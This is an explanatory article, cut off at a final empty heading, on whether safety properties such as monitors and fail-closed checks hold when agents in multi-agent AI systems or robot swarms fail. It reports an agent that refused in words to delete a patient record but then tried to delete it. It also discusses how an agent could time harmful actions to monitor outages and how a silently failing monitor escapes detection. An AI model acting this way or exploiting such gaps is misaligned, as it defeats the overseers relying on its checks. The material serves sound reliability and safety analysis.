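# Whether safety properties survive component failure in multi-agent AI systems

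## What it means for safety to survive a fault

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share a task. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions as it works. It is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a database or a payment service, but sometimes it is a robot. Companies use these groups for much the same reasons they divide work among people. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hiring a new employee, where an agent in the personnel department processes the hire and has to coordinate with other agents that set up computer access and payroll.

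Some agents in these groups do the work, while others oversee it by checking results, blocking dangerous steps or assigning tasks. An overseeing agent can crash, make mistakes or keep running without checking anything, and operators sometimes remove one to save money or time. Inspecting each agent separately doesn't establish whether the group stays safe when this happens because, as Reid and colleagues warn, a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe as a whole.

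Computer scientists developed most of the vocabulary for this problem between the 1970s and the 1990s, for ordinary programs that run as several processes at once. It applies quite well to AI agents, with one large exception concerning what anyone can prove.

### A system of five agents

A retailer might handle refund requests with five agents. The first worker reads the customer's file and calculates what the retailer owes. The second worker writes the reply and issues the payment. A critic reviews the workers' output and accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. A monitor checks each action (a payment, a change to a record, an email) just before it takes effect and allows or blocks it. A coordinator, often called an orchestrator, splits each request into parts, assigns them and combines the results.

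The critic checks the quality of the work, so it should flag a refund that is two euros short. The monitor checks whether actions are permitted, and it should stop a payment to an account unrelated to the customer. In practice one model may do both jobs, but failing at one has different consequences from failing at the other.

Removing an agent is also different from having it fail. Researchers remove agents in ablations, experiments that take out one component and measure what changes. If they remove the critic, drafts go straight to the coordinator, and the operators know that nobody reviews them. If the critic fails instead, drafts still go to it, and the coordinator still treats whatever comes back as the outcome of a review.

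| Agent | If the operators remove it | If it fails in place |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The other worker does both jobs | Its part never arrives, or arrives wrong |
| Critic | Drafts go out with no review | Drafts wait for a verdict, or go out with a worthless one |
| Monitor | Actions take effect unchecked | Actions wait, or take effect unchecked while the logs still show a monitor |
| Coordinator | The workers divide the task between themselves | Requests pile up, or the workers receive contradictory assignments |

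An ablation measures how much a component contributes, which is only indirect evidence of what would happen if the component failed. Failure can do more harm than removal because the other agents keep relying on the broken component.

### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced the terms "safety property", a statement that something will not happen, and "liveness property", a statement that something must happen. In a later retrospective, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. For the refund system, "no payment takes effect without the monitor's approval" is a safety property, and "every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property.

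Lamport's example helps show why a fault can affect safety and liveness differently. One process, the producer, puts messages into a buffer that holds up to *b* messages, and a second process, the consumer, takes them out. Each keeps a counter. The producer compares the counters before every step and waits if they differ by *b*, because the buffer is then full; the consumer waits if they are equal. The safety property is that the buffer always holds between zero and *b* messages. Lamport proves it by showing that it holds at the start and that no step of either process can make it false.

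That proof doesn't require both processes to keep running. If the consumer stops permanently, the producer fills the buffer and waits forever. It still never puts a message into a full buffer, but no further messages are delivered. Lamport remarks that proving liveness requires ruling out executions in which only one process ever runs, but that these executions make no difference to safety.

Alpern and Schneider gave the exact definitions eight years later in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of acceptable runs. A property *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* begins with a finite sequence of states that no continuation can turn into a run in *P*. In other words, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has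 some continuation that gives a run in *P*, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen. They also prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" (safety) and "it stops" (liveness).

This formal notion of safety is much narrower than what people usually mean by AI safety, which includes misuse, models with the wrong goals, bias and loss of human control. The bad thing it rules out can be almost anything, even something harmless like an overfull buffer in a music player. A system can keep every safety property its designers wrote down and still do damage they never thought of. The definition also poorly fits harm that builds up gradually, with no single step at which it happens. But it does give a definite answer to whether a given run broke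 the rule.

### Crash, silent and Byzantine faults

Whether a property survives a fault depends on the kind of fault. The mildest is a crash fault, in which the component works correctly up to some moment and then does nothing more. Kangasharju's lecture slides, *Distributed Systems*, list several other kinds, including omission failures, where a server doesn't respond to requests; timing failures, where it responds outside the permitted interval; and response failures, where it responds incorrectly.

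In overseeing agents, the important case is a silent fault, meaning here that a component keeps running and looks healthy but no longer does its job. A monitor with a silent fault still replies to every request in the usual time and format, but the reply is always "allow". Engineers use the similar term "fail-silent" differently, for a component that stops without any notice.

In Lamport's buffer, a consumer that keeps running incorrectly can do more harm than one that crashes. If the consumer keeps advancing its counter without taking any messages out, the counters wrongly indicate free space, and the producer puts a message into a full buffer. The program kept its safety property when the consumer crashed, but loses it here because the producer relies on a counter that is no longer accurate. LibreTexts' *Tolerating Active Faults*, a textbook section, gives the general rule that an algorithm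 can cope only with faults it detects, and that in most cases the only workable way to detect one is to notice an incorrect value. A monitor that approves everything produces no obviously incorrect value, since most actions deserve approval anyway.

The most severe kind is the Byzantine fault, in which a component may do anything, including sending different false messages to different recipients. A Byzantine monitor might approve a payment when the second worker asks, then tell the coordinator that it never did. Designers usually plan for Byzantine faults because an attacker might take control of an agent. To agree on a decision despite *f* such components, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members in the standard setting.

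### Keeping both properties, one, or neither

The classification that connects faults with safety and liveness comes from Anish Arora, Mohamed Gouda and Sandeep Kulkarni. In *Closure and convergence*, Arora and Gouda (1993) began by defining what it means to tolerate a class of faults. A system has a set of legal states, which it occupies during normal operation. Closure means that faults may push the system out of that set, but only into some larger set, which it doesn't leave however many more faults occur. Convergence means that the system returns to a legal state once the faults stop.

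Arora and Kulkarni (1998), in *Detectors and Correctors*, distinguish three types of tolerance by what the system does while it is outside the legal set. Under masking tolerance, the system still satisfies its whole specification, both safety and liveness. Under fail-safe tolerance, it preserves safety but may lose liveness. Under nonmasking tolerance, it may violate any part of its specification for a finite time, after which it behaves correctly again. Gärtner, in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, lists a fourth form, in which the system loses both properties after a fault and has no guarantee of recovery.

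Suppose the refund monitor crashes. If a second monitor takes over at once and refunds continue under the same checks, the system has masked the fault. A common-cause failure, in which the same cause brings down both monitors, would prevent this. If payments stop until the monitor is back, the tolerance is fail-safe. If payments continue unchecked, and an audit the next morning finds the wrong ones and restores the accounts, the tolerance is nonmasking.

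The last of these needs some care because, as Alpern and Schneider say, bad things are irremediable. The audit makes the run correct from some point on, but a wrong payment may already have taken effect. This may be adequate for money that a bank can claw back. If an archive with no backup has been deleted, or a patient's record has been sent to a stranger, correct behaviour later helps very little. A designer who needs protection in such cases needs one of the two types that always preserve safety.

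A system is fault-tolerant only with respect to a stated class of faults. The buffer program, for example, tolerates a consumer that crashes but not one that sends false information. Arora and Kulkarni assume that the number of faults in a run is finite, because liveness can't in general be guaranteed if faults continue forever. In practice, the faults have to stop for long enough for the system to make progress. The theory's guarantees about recovery therefore don't cover a monitor that fails every few minutes and takes longer than that to restart.

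### Detectors and correctors

Arora and Kulkarni also explain what a system must contain to achieve each type. They argue that a fault-tolerant system consists of a system that doesn't tolerate faults plus added detectors and correctors. A detector checks whether a condition holds, and a corrector also makes it hold if it doesn't. Watchdog programs, alarms and acceptance tests are detectors, while voting circuits, reset procedures and rollback are correctors.

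Let *X* be the condition of interest, such as "the retailer owes this payment", and let *Z* be the detector's signal, here the monitor's approval. A detector must meet three conditions. First, whenever *Z* is true, *X* is true, so the detector never approves wrongly. Second, if *X* stays true, *Z* eventually becomes true, so owed payments don't wait forever. Third, once *Z* is true, it stays true unless *X* becomes false. A corrector meets all three conditions and also ensures that *X* eventually becomes true and stays true.

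Their running example is a program that reads a value from one address in memory. The fault is a page fault, in which the address and its value are missing from memory at the start. A program that reads anyway gets an arbitrary value. They build three fault-tolerant versions of the program.

- The fail-safe version first checks whether the address is present, sets a flag if it is, and reads only when the flag is up. With the address missing it may wait forever, but it never returns a wrong value.
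- The nonmasking version has a step that fetches the missing entry from elsewhere, a disk for instance, but lets the read happen at any time. It may return a wrong value at first and returns the right one in the end.
- The masking version fetches the entry, checks that it has arrived, raises the flag and then reads.

The third program is the second with a detector added. *Designing masking fault-tolerance via nonmasking fault-tolerance* (Arora and Kulkarni, 1998) develops this approach into a general method.

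The refund monitor corresponds to the flag, and the coordinator acts as the corrector when it restarts a dead worker or sends back a rejected draft. Arora and Kulkarni prove that when a designer makes an existing program fail-safe by adding conditions to its actions, the result contains a detector for each of those actions, and each detector must itself be fail-safe against the same faults. The requirement for correctors is weaker. Even in a masking system, a fault may disrupt the corrector for a while, as long as it recovers once the faults stop. If this carries over to teams of agents, losing a coordinator should mostly cause delay, while losing a monitor should compromise safety unless the design makes everything wait for the monitor. This prediction assumes a well-built system, because a coordinator that sends out wrong assignments can do harm directly if no detector checks them before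 agents act.

### Graceful degradation

The three types describe what a system does under the faults its designers planned for. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) at Microsoft Research observe that faults sometimes exceed what the designers planned for. For example, a design may assume that no more than two machines fail at once. If three fail, the system either behaves in ways its specification doesn't describe or stops altogether. They recommend complementing fault tolerance with graceful degradation, by which they mean specifying meaningful behaviour for the degraded state.

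*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) gives an earlier and more general way to specify the degraded state. It attaches to a program a family of specifications, each tied to a set of constraints that the environment may or may not allow the program to satisfy. While the program can satisfy all of the constraints, it meets its preferred specification. When a fault makes some of them impossible to satisfy, it drops to a weaker specification, which also permits "undesired but tolerated" behaviour. The paper applies the method to crashed sites, broken networks, attempts to read a value too soon after it is written, and security breaches.

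Herlihy and Wing call the family a relaxation lattice. When the critic and the monitor both work, the refund system guarantees that every reply has been reviewed and every payment approved. If only the monitor works, replies may contain errors, but every payment is still approved. If only the critic works, the system might continue to draft replies but make no payments. If neither works, it could acknowledge requests and queue them for a human. The two middle states are weaker than the first and stronger than the last, but neither is stronger than the other, so the four don't form a single ranking.

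Such a decline is graceful because someone chose each weaker guarantee in advance and the system meets it. A system whose error rate rises gradually as its parts fail may look similar on a chart, but it has no guaranteed minimum level of safety.

*Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* defines graceful degradation differently. A construction degrades gracefully if, once too many of its parts have failed, the whole fails only in the ways that the parts do. If the parts only crash, the whole does nothing worse than crash. By this standard, a refund system degrades gracefully if it halts when its monitor crashes, but not if it starts paying out money unchecked, because one agent's crash has then led the system to act wrongly.

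### A monitor that is down 2% of the time

That last contrast has a common name in engineering. When a check is unavailable, a fail-open system lets actions proceed and a fail-closed system stops them. (Fail-closed is close to Arora and Kulkarni's fail-safe. The slides *Fault tolerance* use "fail-safe" differently again, for arbitrary failures that can do no harm, so the word needs checking wherever it turns up.)

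Suppose the refund system takes a million actions and 1,000 of them are harmful, such as paying somebody the retailer owes nothing. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions, so it misses 50 even if it never breaks. Now suppose the monitor is down 2% of the time, and harmful actions are no more common during an outage than at any other time.

| | Harmful actions that take effect | Actions that the outage halts |
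|---|---|---|
| No outage | 50 | 0 |
| 2% outage, fail-open | 69 | 0 |
| 2% outage, fail-closed | 49 | 20,000 |

While the monitor is working, 98% of the time, it checks 980 harmful actions and misses 49. The other 20 occur during the outage. A fail-open system lets all 20 through, for a total of 69, while a fail-closed system halts them and the total stays at 49. That is lower than the 50 expected with no outage only because the system has done less work. If the retailer queues the halted actions and has the monitor check them afterwards, one of the 20 should get through, which brings the total back to 50.

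The increase from 50 to 69 harmful actions per million is modest on average, but it is concentrated in the fail-open outage, when harmful actions take effect at a rate of 1,000 per million, twenty times the normal rate. If the million actions are a year's work and the outage comes all at once, it lasts about a week, and 20 wrongful payments go out that week instead of the usual one.

If *h* is the number of harmful actions, *c* the share that the monitor catches when it is running and *d* the share of time it is down, then *h*(1 − *c*(1 − *d*)) harmful actions take effect under fail-open. Outages therefore matter more as monitors improve. With a 99% catch rate, 10 of 1,000 harmful actions take effect if the monitor never goes down, and about 30 do if it is down 2% of the time. With a 99.9% catch rate, the numbers are 1 and about 21. Past a certain point, making the monitor more accurate barely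 reduces the number of harmful actions that take effect unless someone also reduces its downtime or changes what the system does during outages.

The assumption that harmful actions are spread evenly over time favors the fail-open design. An attacker, or an agent with bad intentions, may be able to tell when the monitor is down and wait until then to act. If harmful actions are ten times as common during the outage, the fail-open total is 249, while the fail-closed total stays at 49.

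In the example, failing closed holds up 19,980 harmless actions to stop 20 harmful ones, and a business may reasonably decide that this isn't worth it for refunds of a few euros. Failing closed also assumes that stopping is safe. A train can stop on the track when its signals fail, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and stopping an agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply could also be dangerous.

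Whether a system fails closed or fails open is often decided by accident, by how the monitor connects to the rest of the system. If an action needs explicit approval before it takes effect, a crashed monitor sends no approvals and the system fails closed, even if nobody notices the crash. The flag in Arora and Kulkarni's memory program works this way. If actions go ahead unless the monitor raises an alarm, a crash lets them all through and the system fails open. Neither arrangement helps against a silent fault. A monitor that approves everything for 2% of the time yields 69 harmful actions under both, because the fail-closed rule blocks actions only when approvals are missing, and this monitor keeps sending them. Such a fault is also likely to last longer than a crash, because nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

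### Proofs and measured rates

None of the totals in the table is zero, so the safety property "no wrongful payment ever takes effect" strictly fails in all three rows, including the one without an outage. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful actions also isn't a detector in Arora and Kulkarni's sense, because its approval doesn't imply that the payment is in order. The fail-closed system can keep the narrower property that no payment takes effect without approval, which a few lines of conventional code can enforce. An engineer can prove this property much as Lamport proved that the buffer never overflows, but has to measure how good the approvals are.

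Most so-called guarantees about language-model agents are of this second kind, measured rates rather than proofs. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, attribute the difference to what controls the system's next step. In a classical safety-critical system, explicit rules determine that step, and engineers can reason formally about safety and liveness. In a language-model agent, the next step emerges from the text the model generates, so there is no fixed set of steps to check one by one.

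Their own experiment was small, with four tasks and seven models that are all old by now, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It recorded what the agents did with their tools as well as what they wrote, and it found both a safety failure and a liveness failure. The safety failure occurred when an agent was told to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent refused in writing, saying this was unethical and illegal, but then read the database file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. The liveness failure occurred in a harmless task, computing an average profit, where an agent found the right answer early but kept recomputing it until it ran out of turns. Nobody had attacked either agent or broken any part of it.

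Yu and colleagues point to an older design, the Simplex architecture, as a way to recover some certainty. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one that can override it. But in teams of agents, the overseer is often another language model, so the component meant to provide certainty is as unverified as the one it monitors.

A limit on the rate of harm is also a different kind of requirement from a safety property, as Alpern and Schneider define it. Suppose that, in the long run, no more than one action in 10,000 may do harm. However badly a run begins, enough harmless actions afterwards would bring the average back down. Since no finite stretch of behaviour can make the requirement impossible to meet, it is a liveness property by their definition, and a system can meet it fully despite a catastrophic week.

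Measured rates are also uncertain. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to build evidence in stages, from simulations to gradually wider exposure, and to check whether several methods agree. The refund monitor's 95% might come from a test in which it caught 190 of 200 harmful actions. A standard confidence interval would then put the true catch rate between about 91% and 97%, so between 27 and 90 harmful actions per million would get past a fully working monitor. That range is three times as wide as the gap between failing open and failing closed.

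## Robot swarms with partly failed robots

A robot swarm is a group of simple, usually identical robots with no coordinator, critic or monitor. Each robot decides how to move from what it can sense nearby, and everything the group achieves comes from their interaction. For years, most people in the field presumed that swarms tolerate faults more or less automatically, because they have no central controller and plenty of spare robots. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) observed that researchers asserted this much more often than they tested it. The paper's own analysis found the presumption roughly right for robots that fail completely but wrong for some robots that only partly fail.

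### Moving together towards a beacon

The robots have to find a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. No robot has access to its own position or any other robot's. Each one regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours over a short-range radio. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still receive the lost robot's broadcasts. If that number is at or below a threshold, normally two or three, the robot turns round on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. Once it has reconnected, it sets off in a new random direction.

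This rule keeps the group together but doesn't move it towards the beacon. A robot that can see the beacon therefore raises its threshold to infinity, so that it turns back every time it loses a contact. It then moves differently from robots that can't see the beacon, and this difference moves the whole swarm towards the beacon.

*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) used a variant with infrared sensors instead of radio, on small laboratory robots called e-pucks. Each robot steers away from anything too close. After 2.5 seconds without doing so, it turns towards its estimate of the swarm's centre. Each robot also has a sensor that registers only whether light from a beacon reaches it. Robots block one another's view of the beacon, so only those on the near edge of the swarm are lit. Lit robots start avoiding their neighbours at a slightly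 greater distance than shaded ones do, and this difference moves the swarm towards the beacon. A single robot cannot detect the beacon's direction, and in the experiments it took at least five robots to produce this movement, although one robot can avoid collisions by itself.

### Six ways for one robot to fail

Winfield and Nembrini used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method of listing every fault a component can have and working out how each would affect the whole system. They considered six faults, each occurring in one or a few robots (under 5% of the swarm).

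| What fails | What the robot then does | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Stands still or turns on the spot, but keeps communicating | Can hold the swarm in place |
| Radio | Wanders off at random | Loses a robot, which stays loose in the area |
| Avoidance sensors | Can't detect obstacles or other robots | Robot may hit an obstacle or the beacon |
| Beacon sensor | Behaves as if it can't see the beacon | Practically none |
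| Control software | Drives straight ahead or, at worst, stays put | Loses a robot or, at worst, stays in place |
| Everything | Stands still and silent | Practically none |

They checked each fault against five tasks the swarm has to do: stay together, maintain its radio network, move to the beacon, avoid obstacles and surround the beacon. Of the 30 combinations of fault and task, 15 had no effect, 9 had a minor effect and 6 had a serious one. All six serious cases involved a robot that had stopped moving but otherwise still worked.

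A robot that fails completely sends no messages, so the others treat it as an obstacle and steer round it. A robot whose motors have failed still broadcasts, and the others still count it as a neighbour. When the swarm starts to move off, the nearest robots lose contact with the stuck one, and the rule that keeps the swarm together turns them back. Winfield and Nembrini call this anchoring. They rate total failure as the least serious kind for the swarm, even though it is the worst for the individual robot. Much as with a monitor that approves everything, the damage comes from other components continuing to rely on the broken one.

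Their ratings measure harm to the task, though, not harm to anybody nearby. Anchoring is a liveness failure, since the swarm doesn't arrive but also doesn't do anything it shouldn't. The faults that might hurt someone leave a robot wandering loose or driving into things. Winfield and Nembrini label both non-serious, while conceding that they could matter in some circumstances. One application they imagine is a swarm of tiny robots isolating harmful cells in the bloodstream, where a robot that wanders off might well be worse than a swarm that never reaches its target. A safety engineer would have to redo the ratings before relying on the paper's conclusion that swarms deserve to be called robust.

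### Breaking free of a stuck robot

Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled robots in a swarm of ten e-pucks. They measured what they call the self-repair time, which runs from the failure until the last moving robot escapes the failed one's influence.

| Failed robots, out of ten | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if a failed robot caused no delay | 328 s |
| One, completely dead | 387 s |
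| Two, completely dead | 453 s |
| One, motors only | 879 s |
| Two, motors only | 1,279 s, with only 6 of 10 runs reaching the beacon |

Each figure comes from ten runs, and the times varied a great deal. The extra minute for one dead robot is well within that variation, so it may not be a real delay. The delay from a single motor failure is much too large to dismiss as variation. Two dead robots never stopped the swarm. With one robot stuck because of a motor failure, the swarm always got free eventually, although it sometimes left a healthy robot circling the stuck one. With two stuck robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind in the other six.

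### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

The usual argument for redundancy starts from a simple formula. If each of *N* robots fails independently with probability *p*, and one working robot is enough, the system's reliability is 1 − *p*ᴺ, which gets closer to 1 with every robot added. But a swarm that needs at least five robots to move can't rely on one survivor. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore treat it as a *k*-out-of-*N* system, one that works as long as at least *k* of its *N* parts do. Its reliability at time *t* is

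R(t) = Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with q = exp(−t/M)

Here *M* is a robot's mean time before failure, *q* is the probability that a given robot still works at time *t*, and C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots out of *N*. The sum adds the probabilities of having exactly *k* working robots, exactly *k* + 1, and so on up to all *N*. They use eight hours for *M*, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots made by three manufacturers.

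With ten robots and *k* = 5, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300. The swarm moves at 12.4 centimetres a minute, so it covers only about 12 metres before reliability starts to decline.

In this version extra robots still help, because the model treats a failed robot as merely absent. To account for anchoring, Bjerknes and Winfield raised *k* to 90% of *N*, since ten robots could always get away from one stuck robot but not from two. They also set *t* to the self-repair time, which is how long the swarm needs to break free. A swarm's diameter, and so the distance it must travel to clear a stuck robot, grows with the square root of *N*, while its speed falls with the square root of *N*. The self-repair time is therefore proportional to *N*, and the measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot.

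A swarm of ten therefore needs about 15 minutes to free itself. On average 0.3 robots fail in that time, and the swarm can tolerate one failure. A swarm of 40 needs about 59 minutes, during which 4.6 robots fail on average, and it can tolerate four failures. Bjerknes and Winfield estimate the reliability of the 40-robot swarm at 0.5. The share of robots expected to fail during one self-repair passes 10% at around 35 robots, and beyond that size the swarm tends to acquire stuck robots faster than it can leave them behind. More reliable robots allow larger swarms. If *M* rises to 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

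The figure for 40 robots is extrapolated from experiments with ten. It assumes that every failure is of the anchoring kind, that the swarm stays circular and that the 10% allowance holds at any size, which Bjerknes and Winfield admit may not be true. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but the finding that larger swarms are less reliable seems more secure, at least for swarms whose members have to stay together, because a longer escape gives more robots time to fail.

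Winfield and Nembrini had already reached a similar result with a cruder model, in which the reliability of a swarm of *N* robots is (1 − *p*₁)ᴺ − *p*₆ᴺ. Here *p*₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail and *p*₆ the probability that it fails completely. Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them fail completely, but more likely that at least one has failed motors and anchors the swarm, which the model counts as failure. With *p*₁ at 0.001 and *p*₆ at 0.1, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots, too few for the e-puck swarm to move towards its beacon. Millard (2016) concludes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that adding robots can't solve the problem and that a swarm has to deal actively with its failed members.

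### Spotting a robot that looks healthy

Winfield and Nembrini proposed something like an immune response, in which robots recognise partly failed neighbours and isolate them, but recognising them is hard. One common technique is the heartbeat, a regular signal each robot sends while it is running. A missing heartbeat reliably reveals robots that have failed completely, but these do little harm. A robot whose motors have failed can keep sending its heartbeat indefinitely.

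Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, studied detection by sight in simulated two-wheeled robots modelled on young locusts. Each robot tries to keep a fixed distance from every neighbour it sees. The main measure was how well the headings of the healthy robots lined up, on a scale from 0 to 1. In swarms of 25 to 60, robots that were stuck in place again acted as anchors, and the more of them there were, the longer the others took to line up, if they ever did. Larger swarms seemed to degrade more easily for a given percentage of stuck robots. This agrees with the Bristol model, even though the two swarms used different rules and sensors.

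A moving robot can't easily detect that a neighbour is stuck, because everything in its view shifts as it moves. It could subtract its own motion if it could measure that accurately, but wheels slip, and the robot may itself be stuck without detecting it. Shefi and colleagues borrowed a solution from locusts, which walk in short bursts. Each robot moves for one to two seconds, then pauses for a little over half a second to observe its neighbours. It classifies any neighbour that doesn't move during the pause as faulty.

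Two healthy robots that pause at the same moment will each classify the other as faulty. When the robots avoided every suspect, these false alarms split the swarm into groups heading in different directions. The swarm did better when each robot chose at random, at each step, whether to treat a suspect as faulty or healthy, with equal probability. With 8 of 40 robots stuck, this brought the swarm close to the order it would have had with perfect detection. Because some robots are always paused, a swarm with few or no faults moves more slowly than an ordinary swarm would, but it keeps that speed as faults accumulate, while the ordinary swarm slows sharply.

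Intermittent faults are even harder to detect, because a robot may look healthy whenever another robot checks it. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), robots set up backup communication paths before faults occur and compare the information that arrives by different paths. When the information differs, they reroute messages until the fault clears. In tests, the robots reached their intended formations despite the faults and raised few false alarms.

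Some recent work does not test the harder cases. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that its swarms could redistribute work after losing robots in tasks such as search and rescue. But its failed robots stop contributing to motion and to the task, which is close to the kind of failure that was nearly harmless in the Bristol experiments. The paper describes these as representative tests, not a worst-case guarantee.

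### Agreeing on a measurement when some robots send false data

An anchoring robot misleads the others by its position, but a robot can also mislead them by what it reports. This matters when a swarm has to agree on something, such as which path to take or how polluted an area is. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) warn that Byzantine robots, whether malfunctioning or malicious, can make agreement impossible under classical consensus methods. Two years earlier, in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, they had given a proof of concept in which the swarm uses a blockchain to identify and exclude such robots while making a collective decision. A blockchain is a shared record that every member stores and checks. It can also hold programs, called smart contracts, whose results all the members agree on.

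Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) ran a later version on physical robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. They put up to 24 small robots on a floor of black and white tiles and had them agree on the percentage of white tiles, which was 25. Each robot drove roughly at random, read the floor once a second and kept a running estimate. A smart contract then combined the estimates as follows.

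1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. Once there are as many estimates as robots, the contract averages them to get the swarm's first estimate.
3. In each later round, it discards submissions too far from the current swarm estimate and averages the rest.
4. Robots with accepted estimates get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens that the others have lost.

If the contract rejects 3 estimates out of 16, the other 13 robots each gain about nine tokens. Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of the shared record. This income lets robots take part at the start, but the payments soon become rare. A robot that keeps submitting outliers then runs out of tokens and can't submit anything.

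In the hardest test, 9 of the 24 robots (37.5%) always reported that no tiles were white. A plain average would have been about 16%, nine percentage points too low, but the median error with the contract stayed below 2.2 points. Simulations in which the faulty robots reported random values gave similar results. Making the swarm larger did no harm either. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below three points, and agreement took less than twice as long with 120 robots as with 8. The results probably differ from those of the beacon task because a faulty robot here only contributes one bad number, which the contract can discard, and doesn't hold other robots in place.

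Strobel and colleagues chose the constant report of 0% partly to represent a robot stuck on a black tile with its wheels spinning. That robot has much the same defect as the one that anchored the Bristol swarm, but Strobel's swarm has a way to disregard its reports.

The tolerated share of 37.5% is higher than the one-third limit of standard Byzantine agreement, but the faulty robots in these experiments sent false data about the floor and didn't attack the shared record itself. If an attacker controls more than half of the robots, the record can't be trusted. The contract also detects only disagreement, so a dishonest robot could listen to the other estimates and submit one just inside the accepted range, slowly pulling the average its way. To prevent this, Strobel and colleagues suggest making robots commit to an estimate in encrypted form before any estimates are revealed. In one run,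 two honest robots submitted poor estimates early on and earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots for the rest of the experiment. If bad lighting or another shared cause made most of the floor sensors wrong in the same way, the contract would reward the robots with wrong estimates and shut out the few that were right.

The computing load was moderate for such small machines. Average processor use rose from about 5% to 31%, and memory use from 25% to about 40% after an hour. In a simulated ten-hour run with 120 robots, the record grew to 74 megabytes. Delay is a more serious problem, because the robots can add a new block to the record at most once every 15 seconds, and agreement took longer when more robots were faulty. Strobel and colleagues therefore kept the contract out of the robots' low-level control, since a robot about to hit another can't wait for a vote.

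### Rules that each robot enforces for itself

Each robot in these swarms avoids collisions using its own sensors, without needing agreement from the other robots. A robot with working sensors and motors keeps avoiding obstacles even when the swarm has stopped making progress. This independence has become more important now that researchers use language models to direct swarms, because a language model can produce a plan that sends two drones to the same place.

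*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys how engineers combine language models with physical control systems. Du and Chan find that only one of the multi-agent designs they compare offers a real safety guarantee today. In that design, the language model proposes movements and a separate, certified safety filter corrects them before they reach the motors.

One standard kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is zero or more whenever the system is safe. For two drones that must stay at least a metre apart, *h* could be the distance between them minus one metre. The filter passes on the command closest to the proposed one that keeps *h* from falling faster than a set limit, which shrinks as *h* approaches zero. If the limit is half of *h* per second, drones five metres apart may close the gap at up to two metres a second, drones two metres apart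 at up to half a metre a second, and drones one metre apart not at all. The calculation doesn't depend on why the proposed command was bad, so the filter works equally well against careless and malicious plans.

Du and Chan's examples include *SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024), which designs drone displays to music. GPT-4, an older language model, chooses the movements for each beat of a song. An optimisation routine for each drone then looks for a smooth path that reaches the requested positions on time, stays within limits on speed and thrust, and keeps its distance from the neighbouring drones' expected positions. Schuck and colleagues tested this with up to 200 simulated drones and 20 real ones. *SkySim* (2026) uses a simpler and faster safeguard, a potential field that pushes drones apart as they get close, but using such a field doesn't by itself guarantee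 that the push is always strong enough.

With such a filter, the main effect of losing the language model should be worse performance. In Du and Chan's model of these systems, when a call fails, the previous instructions stay in force and the inner controller keeps the drones stable. Arora and Kulkarni's theory would predict this when a coordinator fails but the detectors below it still work.

However, the filters are less independent than they look. In Schuck and colleagues' system, each drone avoids the predicted positions of its neighbours. Each prediction starts from the neighbour's current position but assumes that its motors will respond to commands, which a partly failed drone's motors may not do. Schuck and colleagues also mention that engineers often run such per-drone calculations on one central computer, where a single crash could disable every filter. The guard in *SkySim* needs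 live position data, for example from a motion-capture system, and if all the drones depend on the same cameras, one fault could cut off that data for all of them.

Even a perfect filter on every robot would not protect the properties of the group as a whole. For example, a swarm held in place by one stuck robot can satisfy all of its collision constraints indefinitely. Du and Chan report that researchers almost never certify that a group will still reach agreement or stay coordinated once a language model changes its members' roles and connections. They also warn that one compromised or hallucinating agent can spread errors through the group before anyone detects it. They recommend supplementing the filters on individual agents with guarantees for the whole network, but these guarantees are still mostly a research goal for swarms directed by language models.

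## Reaching agreement when some language-model agents are faulty

The robots that voted on the colour of a floor had a fixed rule for combining their estimates, and the outcome depended mostly on that rule. Teams of language-model agents often have no such rule and instead exchange messages until they seem to agree on an answer, a plan or whether to approve an action. Around 1980, computer scientists worked out how many faulty members a group can have and still reach agreement, and researchers have recently started comparing groups of language models with that limit. Nearly all of their experiments measure agreement or accuracy, not harm.

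### Three generals and one traitor

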